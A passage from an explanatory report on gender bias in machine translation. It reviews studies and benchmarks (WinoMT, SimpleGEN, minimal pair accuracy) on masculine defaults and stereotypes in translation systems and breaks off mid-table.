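So far, the example has assumed that the feminine form has a substantial probability and that decoding discards it. For some sentences, the feminine form has very little probability to begin with. For example, the original models tested by Staliūnaitė and colleagues produced only masculine nouns for the sentence about a mechanic referred to as "they".

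Their study also tested whether a standard debiasing method makes models appropriately uncertain. The method changes the vectors of English occupation words to remove their association with either gender. The table shows how much the samples varied for the OPUS-MT models. Higher numbers mean more variation, which an unbiased model should show when the gender is unspecified.

| Target language | Original, gender stated | Original, gender open | Debiased, gender stated | Debiased, gender open |
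|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.23 | 1.12 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| French | 1.79 | 1.43 | 1.21 | 1.08 |
| Ukrainian | 1.96 | 2.16 | 1.98 | 2.15 |
| Russian | 1.56 | 1.68 | 1.05 | 0.97 |

Debiasing narrowed the gap between the two French figures, but translations still varied less when the sentence did not state the gender. The Spanish and Ukrainian gaps hardly changed. The Russian model had shown the desired pattern before debiasing and lost it afterwards. On sentences that state the gender, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every language, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the change in Russian.

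In the samples for the mechanic sentence with "they", the debiased Spanish, French and Russian models still produced only masculine nouns. The debiased Ukrainian model produced a feminine noun in all 128 samples, where the original had produced only masculine ones. Counting feminine forms would make this look like a large improvement, but the model still produced only one gender, and the measure of variation correctly fell for this sentence, from 2.38 to 2.03.

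With "she" in the source, the original Spanish model used a feminine noun in 43 of the 128 samples, and the debiased one in 55. Debiasing raised the probability of a feminine noun from 34% to 43%, which is still less than half. A system that returned the more probable gender would use a masculine noun for the mechanic both before and after debiasing, so the user would see no difference.

Although the Spanish and French models translated better overall than the other two, they were no better at being uncertain when appropriate. Within each model, however, better-translated sentences tended to show less sign of bias.

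### Why not choose at random?

Beam search hides the 15%, so a developer might consider sampling every translation instead. Across many users, "the doctor" would then be translated as a woman about 15% of the time. This would remove the amplification, but not the original imbalance or the model's near-certainty about the mechanic's gender.

Sampling would be worse for an individual user, because the same sentence could come back with "el doctor" one time and "la doctora" the next. With an 85/15 split between the genders, a text with ten sentences about one doctor, translated separately, would change the doctor's gender at least once with probability 1 − (0.85¹⁰ + 0.15¹⁰), or about 80%. Sampling would also introduce errors where the source does state the gender. If a model gave the correct feminine form 80% probability, search would normally get it right, but sampling would get it wrong one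 time in five.

Sampling chooses every word at random, not only the gendered ones, and this lowers translation quality. In the English–German news test by Eikema and Aziz, a random sample scored 20.5 on METEOR and beam search scored 34.9. Roberts and colleagues found that their fully trained model scored 14 BLEU points higher with search than with sampling. Both metrics compare a translation with a human reference. A developer could restrict the random choice to gendered words and keep them consistent throughout a text, but the user would still get a randomly chosen gender without being told so.

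Eikema and Aziz recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding as a compromise. The system draws several samples (30 in their experiments) and returns the one most similar to the others on average. This recovered most of the lost quality for English–German (31.5) and beat beam search from English into Nepali and Sinhala. They did not examine gender, but the method would probably also favour the majority gender. If two translations of the same gender have a similarity of 1, and two that differ in gender have a lower similarity s, then with 85% masculine samples a masculine candidate averages 0.85 + 0.15s and a feminine one 0.15 + 0.85s. The masculine average is higher for any s below 1, and this is also true with 55% masculine samples.

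More recent systems may use a quality estimation model to choose among sampled translations. In the experiment by Zaranis and colleagues, this raised translation quality against both masculine and feminine references but barely changed the gap in favor of masculine forms. *When is more search useful?* (2026), a study of such methods, leaves their interaction with gender bias to future work. *ConGA* (2026) reports that two recent systems built on large language models still mostly used masculine forms for people whose gender the English left open.

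All these methods return a single translation, so even if the choice of gender were perfectly balanced, the user could not tell from the translation that the source left the gender open. Some products therefore show two versions.

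## Which gender stereotypes do translation systems absorb?

When a sentence doesn't specify a nurse's or surgeon's gender, a system that returns only its most probable translation tends to choose the same gender for that occupation every time. Researchers identify these choices by translating many sentences that leave gender open and counting how often each gender appears for each occupation.

### Telling a masculine default from a stereotype

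As with training data, an overall count of masculine forms can't separate a masculine default from a stereotype.

Pikuliak, Hrckova and colleagues (2023), in *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders*, proposed a pair of measures that keeps the patterns apart. They hired five professional translators to write English sentences that each express one of 16 stereotypes, seven about women and nine about men, and kept 3,565 first-person sentences after checks. "I am emotional" doesn't reveal the speaker's gender, but the Slovak translation has to be "Som emotívny" for a man or "Som emotívna" for a woman. The masculine rate for a stereotype is the share of its sentences that come back in the masculine. If p_m is the average rate for the stereotypes about men and p_f the average for those about women, then

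masculine default = (p_m + p_f) / 2

stereotyping = p_m − p_f

The table applies these formulas to three imaginary systems and to the average of the real ones.

| System | p_m | p_f | Masculine default | Stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Follows every stereotype | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 points |
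| Average of the real systems | 86% | 70% | 78% | 16 points |

A system that always uses the masculine gets a perfect score on a test for stereotyping, because it gives leaders and emotional speakers the same gender. A developer who tracked only that score could improve it by removing the last feminine translations.

The masculine default also limits how much stereotyping is possible. With 78% masculine translations overall, a system that used the feminine only in sentences about stereotypically female traits would reach at most 44 points. Pikuliak and colleagues describe many systems as close to this limit, though the average of 16 is well below it.

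The real systems were Amazon Translate, DeepL, Google Translate and NLLB, translating into nine Slavic languages, which gave 32 combinations of system and language. All 32 showed some stereotyping, and all except Amazon Translate from English into Russian also used the masculine more often than the feminine. Systems with a weaker masculine default tended to stereotype more.

### A thousand occupations in twelve languages

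In an early large test, *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) put 1,019 occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics into simple sentences, such as the Turkish "o bir doktor" ("he or she is a doctor"), in 12 languages that don't require a gendered pronoun. They translated the sentences into English with Google Translate, which then gave only one translation per query. Of the translations, 58.9% had a male pronoun, 11.8% a female one and 15.9% a neutral one. The researchers could not identify a pronoun in the rest.

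| Job group | Female pronoun | Male pronoun | Neutral pronoun | Women in these US jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 23.5% | 53.0% | 9.1% | 73% |
| Healthcare | 23.3% | 49.6% | 15.5% | 75% to 87% |
| Production | 14.3% | 51.2% | 18.2% | 29% |
| Farming, fishing, forestry | 12.2% | 62.2% | 14.7% | 23% |
| Legal | 11.9% | 72.6% | 10.7% | 53% |
| Service | 10.5% | 59.5% | 16.5% | 4% to 76% |
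| Arts and entertainment | 10.4% | 67.3% | 11.5% | 47% |
| Corporate | 9.2% | 66.0% | 14.9% | 40% to 54% |
| Construction and extraction | 8.6% | 61.9% | 17.5% | 3% |
| Science, technology, engineering, mathematics | 4.2% | 71.6% | 11.2% | 16% to 47% |

(Where the last column gives a range, the group combines several categories in the employment figures.)

Every row shows the masculine default. Even in education and healthcare, "he" was more than twice as common as "she". The differences between rows follow gender stereotypes, with "she" more than five times as common in healthcare as in science and engineering.

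The source language made at least as much difference as the job. Female pronouns appeared in 34% of the translations from Finnish and Hungarian, but in 3% of those from Turkish and none from Japanese. Male pronouns appeared in 88% of those from Malay. Basque mostly produced neutral pronouns, and many sentences with no identifiable pronoun.

Some of this variation may come from the test sentences. One Hungarian example in the paper is "ő egy ápolónő", which Google Translate rendered as "she's a nurse". "She" was correct, because "nő" means "woman" and "ápolónő" means "female nurse". Other nouns that specify a woman would also raise the female share for Hungarian without the system having to infer gender.

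### Which jobs come out feminine

Few people translate sentences with as little context as "o bir doktor". In *Assumed Identities*, Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) tested whether the added context in longer texts changes which gender a system chooses. They used a language model to write 9,805 short English stories, news reports, statements, conversations and presentations, covering all 436 occupations in an international classification of jobs. Experts in gender studies, sociology and social policy discarded texts that revealed the person's gender.

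Six systems translated the texts into French and Greek: Google Translate, two sizes of NLLB, the open translation model M2M100, and the language models EuroLLM and Claude 3.5. On average, they kept the gender open in fewer than 15% of cases. Of the remaining translations, between 83% and 97% were masculine in French and between 79% and 98.5% in Greek, depending on the system. For Google Translate, the figures were 96% in French and 98.5% in Greek.

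The researchers then sorted occupations by how masculine or feminine people had rated them in a 1975 study. The table shows their results converted to the share of masculine translations.

| System | French: masculine jobs | French: neutral jobs | French: feminine jobs | Greek: masculine jobs | Greek: neutral jobs | Greek: feminine jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB (600 million parameters) | 98% | 97% | 53.5% | 97% | 97% | 57% |
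| NLLB (1.3 billion) | 89.5% | 83.5% | 40.5% | 87.5% | 86% | 57% |
| M2M100 | 97.5% | 98.5% | 71% | 98.5% | 97.5% | 67% |
| EuroLLM | 97.5% | 93.5% | 45.5% | 96% | 89% | 39% |
| Google Translate | 98% | 97.5% | 54.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 | 97.5% | 93% | 38.5% | 98.5% | 97.5% | 48% |

The systems used masculine forms almost as often for jobs with no strong gender stereotype, such as visual artist and high school teacher, as for stereotypically masculine jobs, such as miner, house builder and judge. Feminine forms dominated for a short list of jobs, including midwife, nurse and supervisor of cleaning and housekeeping staff, and this list was largely the same in all six systems and both languages. Apparently, a masculine association changes little because the systems already default to masculine forms, and it takes a strong feminine association to overcome that default.

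The extra context rarely changed the gender the systems chose. On average, they gave 374 of the 436 occupations the same gender in more than 80% of the texts, and 293 the same gender every time. Only about 30 occupations had a masculine share between 30% and 70%. A nurse in a news report got the same gender as a nurse in a story, as one would expect from systems that apply the majority gender as a rule. The larger NLLB model varied more, with just over 90 occupations in that 30% to 70% range, while the smaller one had 15 in French and 10 in Greek.

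The list of feminine jobs is even shorter for translation from Basque, where nurse was the only occupation that several systems consistently made feminine. This finding comes from *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, which adapted the WinoMT sentences into 1,827 Basque ones, based on a glossary of 78 occupations. Basque has no word for "he" or "she", so the pronouns that identify a person's gender in English disappear. Fifteen systems, including Google Translate, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, translated the sentences into Spanish, and all but one also translated them into French.

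The study measured bias with GRAPE, a score that Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues had introduced:

GRAPE = (p − r) / r

Here p is the share of masculine translations and r is the expected share, such as the share of men in the job. A score of 0 means the two are equal, and a score of 1 means masculine forms are twice as common as expected. "Housekeeper" had the highest average scores, at 23.4 in Spanish and 24.6 in French. The scores are easier to compare when converted back into shares.

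| Occupation | Women in the Basque workforce | GRAPE, Spanish | Masculine share, Spanish | Masculine share, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housekeeper | 96.5% | 23.4 | 85% | 90% |
| Tailor | 92.7% | 12.4 | 98% | 99% |
| Receptionist | 89.3% | 7.7 | 93% | 95% |
| Hairdresser | 86.2% | 5.9 | 95% | 95% |

Housekeepers have by far the highest score but the lowest masculine share. The score is high because the formula divides by the share of men, which is only 3.5% for housekeepers. The shares are approximate, since the same conversion for cashiers gives slightly more than 100%. Still, all these jobs were translated mostly as masculine, though women do most of them.

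The same project also tested translation into Basque, where the system has no gendered form to choose. It used 363 Spanish sentences and 155 English ones, each in a masculine and a feminine version, and compared the quality of the translations. Most differences between the two versions were small and not statistically significant. Google Translate scored 0.26 points higher out of 100 on the masculine Spanish sentences and 0.01 points higher on the masculine English ones. The strong preference therefore seems to arise mainly when the target language requires a gendered form.

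### Adjectives, activities and family

Most of the tests use occupations, partly because they are easy to list and to compare with employment figures. Google also mentioned adjectives in its 2018 account of the bias.

Prates and colleagues tested 21 adjectives the same way they tested occupations. "Guilty" produced a male pronoun in 73% of translations and never a female one. "Proud" produced 73% male and 9% female pronouns, and "brave" and "cruel" each produced 64% male and 9% female. Only "shy" and "happy" leaned female, each with 36% female and 27% male. These percentages are all multiples of one eleventh, so each adjective was apparently translated eleven times, with "shy" producing four female pronouns and three male ones. The paper's conclusion also describes "desirable" as more often female than other adjectives, but its table gives 9% female and 36% male. The contrast between "guilty"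 and "shy" may be real, but the test is too small to rank the adjectives.

Pikuliak and colleagues provide much stronger evidence, with about 200 sentences for each of their 16 stereotypes. They ranked the stereotypes from most to least feminine for every combination of system and language. Sentences about being beautiful were the most feminine in 31 of the 32 rankings, usually followed by sentences about being neat and diligent. Sentences about leading and being professional were the most masculine.

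The researchers listed "men are sexual" among the stereotypes about men, but its sentences, which talk about sex and desirability, ranked on the feminine side. They suspect the systems learned this from text that sexualises women.

Mentions of family had a similar effect. Among the sentences expressing stereotypes about men, 166 contained a word such as "child", "family" or "partner". Systems translated these sentences in the masculine 78% of the time, compared with 86% for all the sentences about male stereotypes and 70% for those about female ones. The word "children" may make a feminine translation more likely even when the speaker provides for their children, a traditionally masculine role. Pikuliak and colleagues raise the same doubt about "I did not let my emotions take over", which describes self-control but contains the word "emotions".

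This fits the earlier finding by Hackenbuchner and colleagues that words like "scotch" can influence the gender a system gives a consumer in translation. An association between feminine forms and certain topics would be enough to produce much the same result as the stereotype that women are emotional, without the system having anything like that belief. The association would also produce feminine translations in sentences that contradict the stereotype.

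In *Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian*, Mohammadi, Tamborini and colleagues (2025) tested sports and household words as well as jobs and adjectives. Their 333 English words came from a list of analogies generated from word vectors in earlier research, such as "she" is to "sewing" as "he" is to "carpentry". They classed 157 of the words as gender-neutral. Google Translate gave 91 of these a masculine form in Italian, 32 a feminine form and 34 a form without a gender.

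The ratio of nearly three to one is less informative than it looks, because the list includes words for things, such as "baseball" and "briefcase". Every Italian noun has a grammatical gender, so the gender of the Italian word for "briefcase" isn't evidence of a stereotype. Translating "homemaker" as the feminine "casalinga", however, did involve a choice of gender.

Mohammadi and colleagues also compared word vectors before and after translation. For each word w, they calculated

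direction = cos(w, she) − cos(w, he)

with "lei" and "lui" in place of the pronouns for Italian. A positive result means that the word is closer to "she". More than 69% of the English words were closer to "she", but only 45% of the Italian ones were closer to "lei". "Architect" went from 0.15 to −0.09 when it became "architetto". The feminine "architetta", however, scored 0.11, so the measure largely reflects which form Google Translate picked.

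The paper concludes that most of the bias comes from the word vectors used to train translation systems. But its experiment used vectors from FastText, a separate program, and did not examine those inside Google Translate, so it can't show where Google Translate's preference for "architetto" came from.

### Which associations recur across languages and services?

The most consistent stereotype is that nurses are women. Systems made nurses feminine when translating from Turkish into English, from English into French, Greek and Italian, and from Basque into Spanish and French. They also consistently associated midwives and beauty with women wherever researchers tested them. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues compared each system's treatment of occupations in French with its treatment in Greek, and found an average correlation of 0.76. The larger NLLB model was the exception, at 0.48. The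 correlation doesn't show whether the treatment is similar because systems reuse what they learn from one language in another, or because texts in both languages contain similar associations.

Other associations between jobs and gender depend on the languages and the wording. Systems made housekeeping supervisors feminine when translating from English into French and Greek, but made housekeepers mostly masculine from Basque into Spanish and French. In one example from Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, Google Translate made the secretary in an English sentence a woman in Greek. But most of the systems they tested used the masculine for over 80% of the French texts about "administrative and specialised secretaries". In the test by Prates and colleagues, "she" was more common than "he" for healthcare jobs in translations from Finnish and Hungarian, but less common in those from Turkish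 and Japanese.

Most of this evidence concerns European languages and European ideas about gender. Pikuliak and colleagues advise reviewing the stereotypes before using their sentences for other cultures. *EuroGEST* (2025) extended the sentences to 29 languages, and in 20 of those languages at least some of the sentences mark gender. However, it tests language models in general rather than translation systems.

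Commercial services also differ. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) tested six systems on German sentences that state the person's gender, and calculated how much more accurate each was when that gender matched the stereotype for the job. Into Spanish, the gap was 15.6 percentage points for Google Translate, 11.1 for Microsoft Translator and 5.6 for DeepL. Into French, it was 16.2 points for Google Translate and 20.9 for Microsoft Translator, while DeepL was 2.3 points more accurate when the gender went against the stereotype. The gap measures how much stereotypes interfere with correct translation, not which form a service picks when both are correct.

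These figures predate Google's December 2025 announcement that its translation service would use Gemini models for text. The Basque study appeared in 2026, but it tested Google Translate through the developer API, which may not run the same model as the app. Its Google Translate results are the most recent here and still show a clear masculine default.

### Do systems only mirror the workforce?

Prates and colleagues counted a system's output as biased only if it overstated the share of men in a job. They partly accepted the objection to their findings that, if most engineers are men, a system that translates "engineer" with "he" might simply reflect the labour market.

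By that standard it was biased. Averaged over all the occupations, women held 35.9% of the jobs, while 11.8% of the translations used female pronouns. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the second is a share of all translations, including those with a neutral pronoun or none. Among translations with a male or female pronoun, about 17% used the female one, still less than half of women's share of the jobs.

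The output did not follow the workforce job by job either. Women made up 16% of workers in architecture and engineering and 3% in construction and extraction, but "she" appeared in 2.3% of the translations about architects and engineers and 8.6% of those about construction and extraction. Some of the second figure may be noise from obscure job titles, but if the translations had matched the workforce, "she" would have appeared more often for architects and engineers than for construction and extraction workers.

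Prates and colleagues report no correlation between the share of women in a job and the share of female pronouns in the output. That seems too strong, because the correlation between the two shares is about 0.75 across the 22 job categories in their tables, though correlations between averages for large groups are usually higher than those for single jobs. The share of female pronouns partly followed the share of women, but it was much lower and varied much less.

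Later studies found the same combination. For Basque into Spanish, the correlation between translations and employment was 0.39 for Google Translate and ranged from 0.07 to 0.49 across the 15 systems. A correlation shows only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. If women held 20%, 40% and 80% of three jobs and a system used feminine forms for 5%, 10% and 20% of them, the correlation would be perfect, even though the rate of feminine forms was only a quarter of women's actual share in each job.

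Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues also compared the share of masculine forms in the translations with the share of men in the jobs, using European labour statistics from 2011 to 2023. Masculine forms were between 63% and 90% more common in the French translations than men were in the jobs, and between 38% and 72% more common in the Greek ones. The French translations mostly used masculine forms for secretaries, although more than 90% of the people in that occupational group in France in 2023 were women.

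The researchers also tested whether the translations followed stereotypes more closely than employment. For Google Translate in French, the correlation was 0.42 with the stereotype ratings from 1975 and 0.36 with the employment data. The other systems showed a similar or smaller difference in French, and the largest difference in Greek was 0.13. The stereotype ratings had the higher correlation in every case but one, which was a tie. This is weak evidence that the systems follow stereotypes rather than employment, because the comparison covers only 59 groups of jobs and stereotypes partly reflect who does a job. The researchers also say that the output often resembles the labour market of several decades ago, but the study didn't use labour statistics from that period, which would test this directly.

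Defenders of the systems could fairly attribute part of the excess of masculine forms to the generic masculine. This defence differs from the claim that the systems mirror the workforce, because it explains the masculine forms by a grammatical convention rather than by the share of men in each job.

Even a system whose overall share of feminine translations matched the share of women in the workforce could misgender many people. Suppose that women make up 90% of nurses and 10% of engineers, and that a system translates one sentence about each of 100 nurses and 100 engineers. If it makes every nurse a woman and every engineer a man, half of its translations are feminine, which matches the share of women among the 200 people. But it misgenders all 10 male nurses and all 10 female engineers, while everyone else is translated correctly.

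The system could instead match the share within each job by translating a random 90% of the nurses and 10% of the engineers as women. It would then misgender 18 nurses and 18 engineers on average, because the random choice is unrelated to each person's actual gender. The employment share describes a group, so no way of distributing the translations can recover an individual's gender when the sentence leaves it out.

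The best argument for the fixed guess is that choosing the majority gender produces the fewest mistakes. But the systems don't follow that rule consistently, or they would have translated the French secretaries and the Basque hairdressers as women. The rule also puts all the mistakes on people in the minority gender of each occupation, so a female engineer would always be translated as a man.

It is also unclear which workforce should be the benchmark. The workers who appear in writing are not a random sample of the people who do those jobs today. Women make up 93% of tailors in the Basque employment figures, but a Basque novel may be about a tailor in London in 1890.

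## Does the learned preference override gender clues in the sentence?

A translation system normally returns only the more probable gendered form, so sentences that leave the gender open show which form it prefers but not how strongly. Sentences that state the gender test the strength of the preference better, because only one form is correct and the gender clue can contradict the system's preference.

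If a model gives "el doctor" a probability of 85% and "la doctora" 15%, the odds are almost 6 to 1 in favour of the masculine. If the sentence continues "because she worked all night", the pronoun has to raise the odds of the feminine almost sixfold before it becomes the more probable form. For "nurse", at 63% feminine, "he" has to raise the odds of the masculine only 1.7 times. A clue that tripled the odds would therefore correct the gender of "nurse" but not of "doctor".

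Staliūnaitė and colleagues sampled translations of a sentence about a mechanic, using either "they" or "she" as the pronoun. The Ukrainian OPUS-MT model produced no feminine nouns with "they", but produced them in 72 of 128 samples with "she". The Russian model produced none with either pronoun.

### Sentences with a pronoun and two people

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, the test set that several earlier experiments used. It combines Winogender and WinoBias, two collections of sentences that researchers wrote to test whether software can work out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", "her" must be the doctor, so a Spanish translation needs "la doctora". The test ignores the nurse's gender, which the sentence doesn't specify. People agree on the answer to such sentences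 about 95% of the time.

The set has 3,888 sentences. The pronoun marks the person as male in 1,826 and female in 1,822, and is neutral in 240. Most of the sentences also fall into two groups of 1,584, a division that comes from WinoBias and is based on US employment figures. The stereotypical group has, for example, female nurses and male mechanics, and the anti-stereotypical group has the reverse. A system that used the pronoun to determine gender would do equally well on both groups.

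Scoring needs no human translation. One program links each English word to its counterpart in the output, and another determines the gender of the word linked to the occupation. Native speakers checked samples from every system and language, and agreed with the programs 87% of the time on average, compared with 90% agreement among themselves. Some errors are unavoidable, since Spanish "sastre" (tailor) has no feminine form and the Hebrew words for a male and a female baker are normally spelled the same.

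Gender is harder to score in Russian. Staliūnaitė and colleagues point out that the feminine forms of some Russian job titles can sound derogatory, so speakers may combine a masculine noun with a feminine verb. OPUS-MT sometimes did this for a female courier. WinoMT bases its score on the noun, so it would count the translation as wrong.

Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial services and two research models. The table gives some of the results, which are now mainly of historical interest. The two gaps are differences in F1, a score that falls with both missed and mistaken uses of a form.

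| Service and target language | Correct gender | Gap in favour of men | Gap in favour of stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate, Spanish | 53.1% | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Google Translate, French | 63.6% | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| Google Translate, Italian | 39.6% | 32.9 | 21.5 |
| Google Translate, Hebrew | 53.7% | 7.9 | 37.8 |
| Google Translate, German | 59.4% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Microsoft Translator, German | 74.1% | 0.0 | 30.2 |

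(According to *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*, the published code calculates the stereotype gap from accuracy instead.)

Every system did better on the stereotypical half in every language it translated into. Microsoft's German translations had the highest accuracy and were equally good for men and women overall, but they had one of the larger stereotype gaps. The scoring also counts a translation as wrong when the software can't identify a gender, so a score below 50%, like the one for Italian, doesn't mean that a system did worse than choosing between two forms at random.

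One WinoMT sentence refers to a baker as "she" in the clause "because she always messes up the kitchen". Google Translate correctly translated "she" as "ella" but used the masculine "el panadero" for the baker, so it translated the pronoun without applying its gender to the noun. When Stanovsky and colleagues changed "the baker" to "the pretty baker", the translation became "la panadera bonita". Adding "pretty" for women and "handsome" for men throughout the set raised Google Translate's accuracy from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish and from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian. Stereotyped adjectives therefore sometimes worked where pronouns had not, perhaps because the adjective stands next to the noun.

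The WinoMT sentences are artificial, and Stanovsky and colleagues warned that a system could easily overfit to them. This warning applies to later systems that developers tuned to do well on WinoMT.

### One person, one clue

A system may get a WinoMT sentence wrong because its learned preference outweighed the pronoun or because it attached the pronoun to the wrong person. *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation* (Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) rules out the second explanation with SimpleGEN, a test whose sentences each describe only one person in at most 12 words or word pieces. Examples are "My sister is a physician" and "That physician is a funny lady!" When four commercial services translated the second example into Spanish, all four used the masculine noun "médico" for the physician while also calling her a "dama" (lady)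 or "mujer" (woman).

The test has 1,332 stereotypical sentences and as many anti-stereotypical ones. A dictionary of acceptable Spanish and German nouns determines whether each translation is correct, incorrect or inconclusive. The baseline English–Spanish model, which Renduchintala and colleagues trained on 4 million sentence pairs, was right on 80.9% of the stereotypical sentences and 44.2% of the anti-stereotypical ones.

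| Person in the sentence | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|
| Man in a stereotypically male job | 88.2% | 74.2% |
| Woman in a stereotypically female job | 69.4% | 57.5% |
| Man in a stereotypically female job | 48.1% | 52.3% |
| Woman in a stereotypically male job | 41.7% | 31.6% |

Both patterns from the ambiguous sentences also appear here. Accuracy was higher for men than for women when the job fitted the stereotype, and it fell for both when the job didn't. These errors can't come from matching a pronoun to the wrong person, since each sentence has only one person it could refer to.

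Renduchintala and colleagues then measured the effects of making a model faster. They trained versions with fewer layers in the part that generates the translation, and versions with "average attention", which replaces the learned weighting of previously generated words with a plain average. They also stored the models' numbers at lower precision and tried greedy search instead of beam search. They trained each model three times and averaged the results.

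| Model | Spanish BLEU | Spanish, stereotypical | Spanish, anti-stereotypical | German BLEU | German, stereotypical | German, anti-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with beam search | 33.2 | 80.9% | 44.2% | 27.2 | 67.7% | 39.7% |
| Greedy search | 32.7 | 79.5% | 44.9% | 26.7 | 65.0% | 39.2% |
| Average attention | 32.9 | 78.6% | 37.8% | 27.1 | 68.5% | 33.0% |
| All changes combined | 31.1 | 73.1% | 34.9% | 24.7 | 61.0% | 23.3% |

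Greedy and beam search gave similar results, as expected, since both look for a highly probable translation. Average attention was more harmful. It lowered BLEU by 0.3 points in Spanish and 0.1 in German, which most developers would accept, but it reduced accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences by more than 6 percentage points in both languages.

Combining the changes cut translation time by about 80%. In German, BLEU fell by 9% of its original value, accuracy on stereotypical sentences by 10%, and accuracy on anti-stereotypical ones by 41%. For women in stereotypically male jobs, accuracy fell by more than half, from 31.6% to 14.8%. BLEU and gender accuracy use different scales, so their percentage losses are only loosely comparable. But SimpleGEN measures stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences on the same scale, and the difference between 10% and 41% is hard to explain as a general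 loss of quality. A faster model may be worse at using gender clues and so rely more on its learned preference, though the experiment did not test this.

### Correct answers that don't depend on the clue

A system may translate gender correctly without using the clue. Suppose it ignores pronouns and always translates librarians as women and mechanics as men. It will be right on every stereotypical sentence and wrong on every anti-stereotypical one, for an overall accuracy of 50%. A system that always uses the masculine will also score 50%.

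*Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter measure, minimal pair accuracy. It matches sentences from the two halves of WinoMT into pairs that differ only in the pronoun. In one pair, a librarian who knows a lot about books is "she" in one sentence and "he" in the other. A model gets credit for a pair only if it translates the occupation correctly in both sentences, so the two imaginary systems would score zero.

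The study tested translation from English into Italian by OPUS-MT, NLLB-200 and mBART, another freely available model for many languages. The fifth column shows how many pairs had exactly one correct version, which follows from the accuracy on each half and on the pairs.

| Model | Stereotypical half | Anti-stereotypical half | Both versions right | Exactly one right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
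| OPUS-MT | 55.7% | 34.2% | 6.1% | 78% | 16% |
| NLLB-200 | 74.9% | 47.3% | 30.2% | 62% | 8% |
| mBART | 76.6% | 54.0% | 38.5% | 54% | 8% |

In most pairs, every model got one sentence right and the other wrong, as happens when the translation keeps the same gender whatever the pronoun. OPUS-MT consistently followed the pronoun in about one case in sixteen, so its 34.2% accuracy on the anti-stereotypical half overstates how often it relies on the pronoun. Most of its correct translations in that half involved men, probably because it would have used the masculine anyway.

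Stereotypically female jobs accounted for 82% of the successful pairs for OPUS-MT, 69% for NLLB-200 and 62% for mBART. All three models produced both "la bibliotecaria" and "il bibliotecario" for the librarian, but none produced "la meccanica" for the mechanic. When a woman had a stereotypically male job, accuracy was 9.2% for OPUS-MT, 24.2% for NLLB-200 and 35.9% for mBART. For a man in a stereotypically female job, it was between 59.1% and 71.9%.

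This matches the odds calculation. "He" can reverse the preference for a female librarian because that preference is usually moderate, but "she" has to overcome both a stereotype and the masculine default to make a mechanic female. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) later added a separate measure of the default, the share of masculine forms when "they" replaces the pronoun, and applied both measures to translators built on large language models.

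### How the clue travels through the network

The models in these tests have an encoder, which reads the source and gives each word a vector that reflects its context, and a decoder, which uses those vectors to write the translation. In many WinoMT sentences, the pronoun comes after the occupation. When the decoder writes "il" or "la" for the librarian, it hasn't yet translated the pronoun, so the gender clue has to come from the encoder.

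Manna and colleagues looked for it in the encoder's attention weights, which control how much each word's vector takes from every other word. Each layer has several sets of these weights, called heads, and within each head the weights for a word add up to 1. In a 13-word sentence, an even spread would give each word about 0.08. The researchers used only pairs that the model had translated correctly and looked for heads in which the occupation's weight on the pronoun was clearly higher than that.

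OPUS-MT had one such head, in its second layer, while NLLB-200 and mBART had at least two, in deeper layers. Feminine pronouns tended to attract strong attention in a few heads, while attention to masculine pronouns was weaker and more spread out, especially in OPUS-MT and mBART. NLLB-200 had some heads that responded more to feminine pronouns and others that responded more to masculine ones. One interpretation is that a model needs a signal only to depart from the masculine.

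The attention weights don't prove this. A head can give a pronoun a large weight without affecting the output, and Manna and colleagues did not change any weights to see whether the translation changed. Most of the successful pairs also involve stereotypically female jobs, so most of the feminine pronouns in the analysis agreed with the stereotype. A difference between "she" and "he" could therefore partly reflect whether the pronoun was expected.

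Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Gender Translation Errors to Identify Information Flows*, tested how gender carries over from French to English, using more controlled sentences. All 3,394 have the form "la boulangère a terminé son travail" ("the baker has finished her work"). French marks the baker's gender in the article, the noun or both, but "son" agrees with "travail" and can mean "his" or "her". English doesn't mark gender in "the baker", but the translation has to choose between "his" and "her". The model, trained on 4.8 million sentence pairs, chose the correct pronoun for 76.5% of subjects with a masculine article and a gendered noun, and for 33.1% of the feminine equivalents. Some errors were "its" or "their", and some feminine job titles, such as "cafetière", also name machines.

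The model might not have encoded that the baker was a woman, or it might have encoded this and not used it. To find out, Wisniewski and colleagues trained simple classifiers to guess the subject's gender from the vector of a single other word. With vectors from the encoder's last layer, the classifiers were right 87.9% of the time on average, compared with about 50% in a control with shuffled labels. Even the vector for the full stop contained information about the baker's gender.

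The researchers then altered the French sentences:

- Replacing "le" or "la" with "chaque" ("each"), which has one form, reduced the classifiers' accuracy to about 71%.
- Adding an adjective that always shows gender, "français" or "française", raised it to between 97% and 100%.
- Inserting a clause about another person, such as "que cette femme critiquait" ("whom this woman criticised"), left it between 80% and 91%.

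The encoder therefore captures the gender well, even with a distraction nearby. To measure how much of this information reaches the pronoun, the researchers compared the translation model with a language model they had trained on the English half of the same data. Both models received "The baker has finished", but only the translation model received the French sentence.

| French subject | "his" without the French | "her" without the French | "his" with the French | "her" with the French |
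|---|---|---|---|---|
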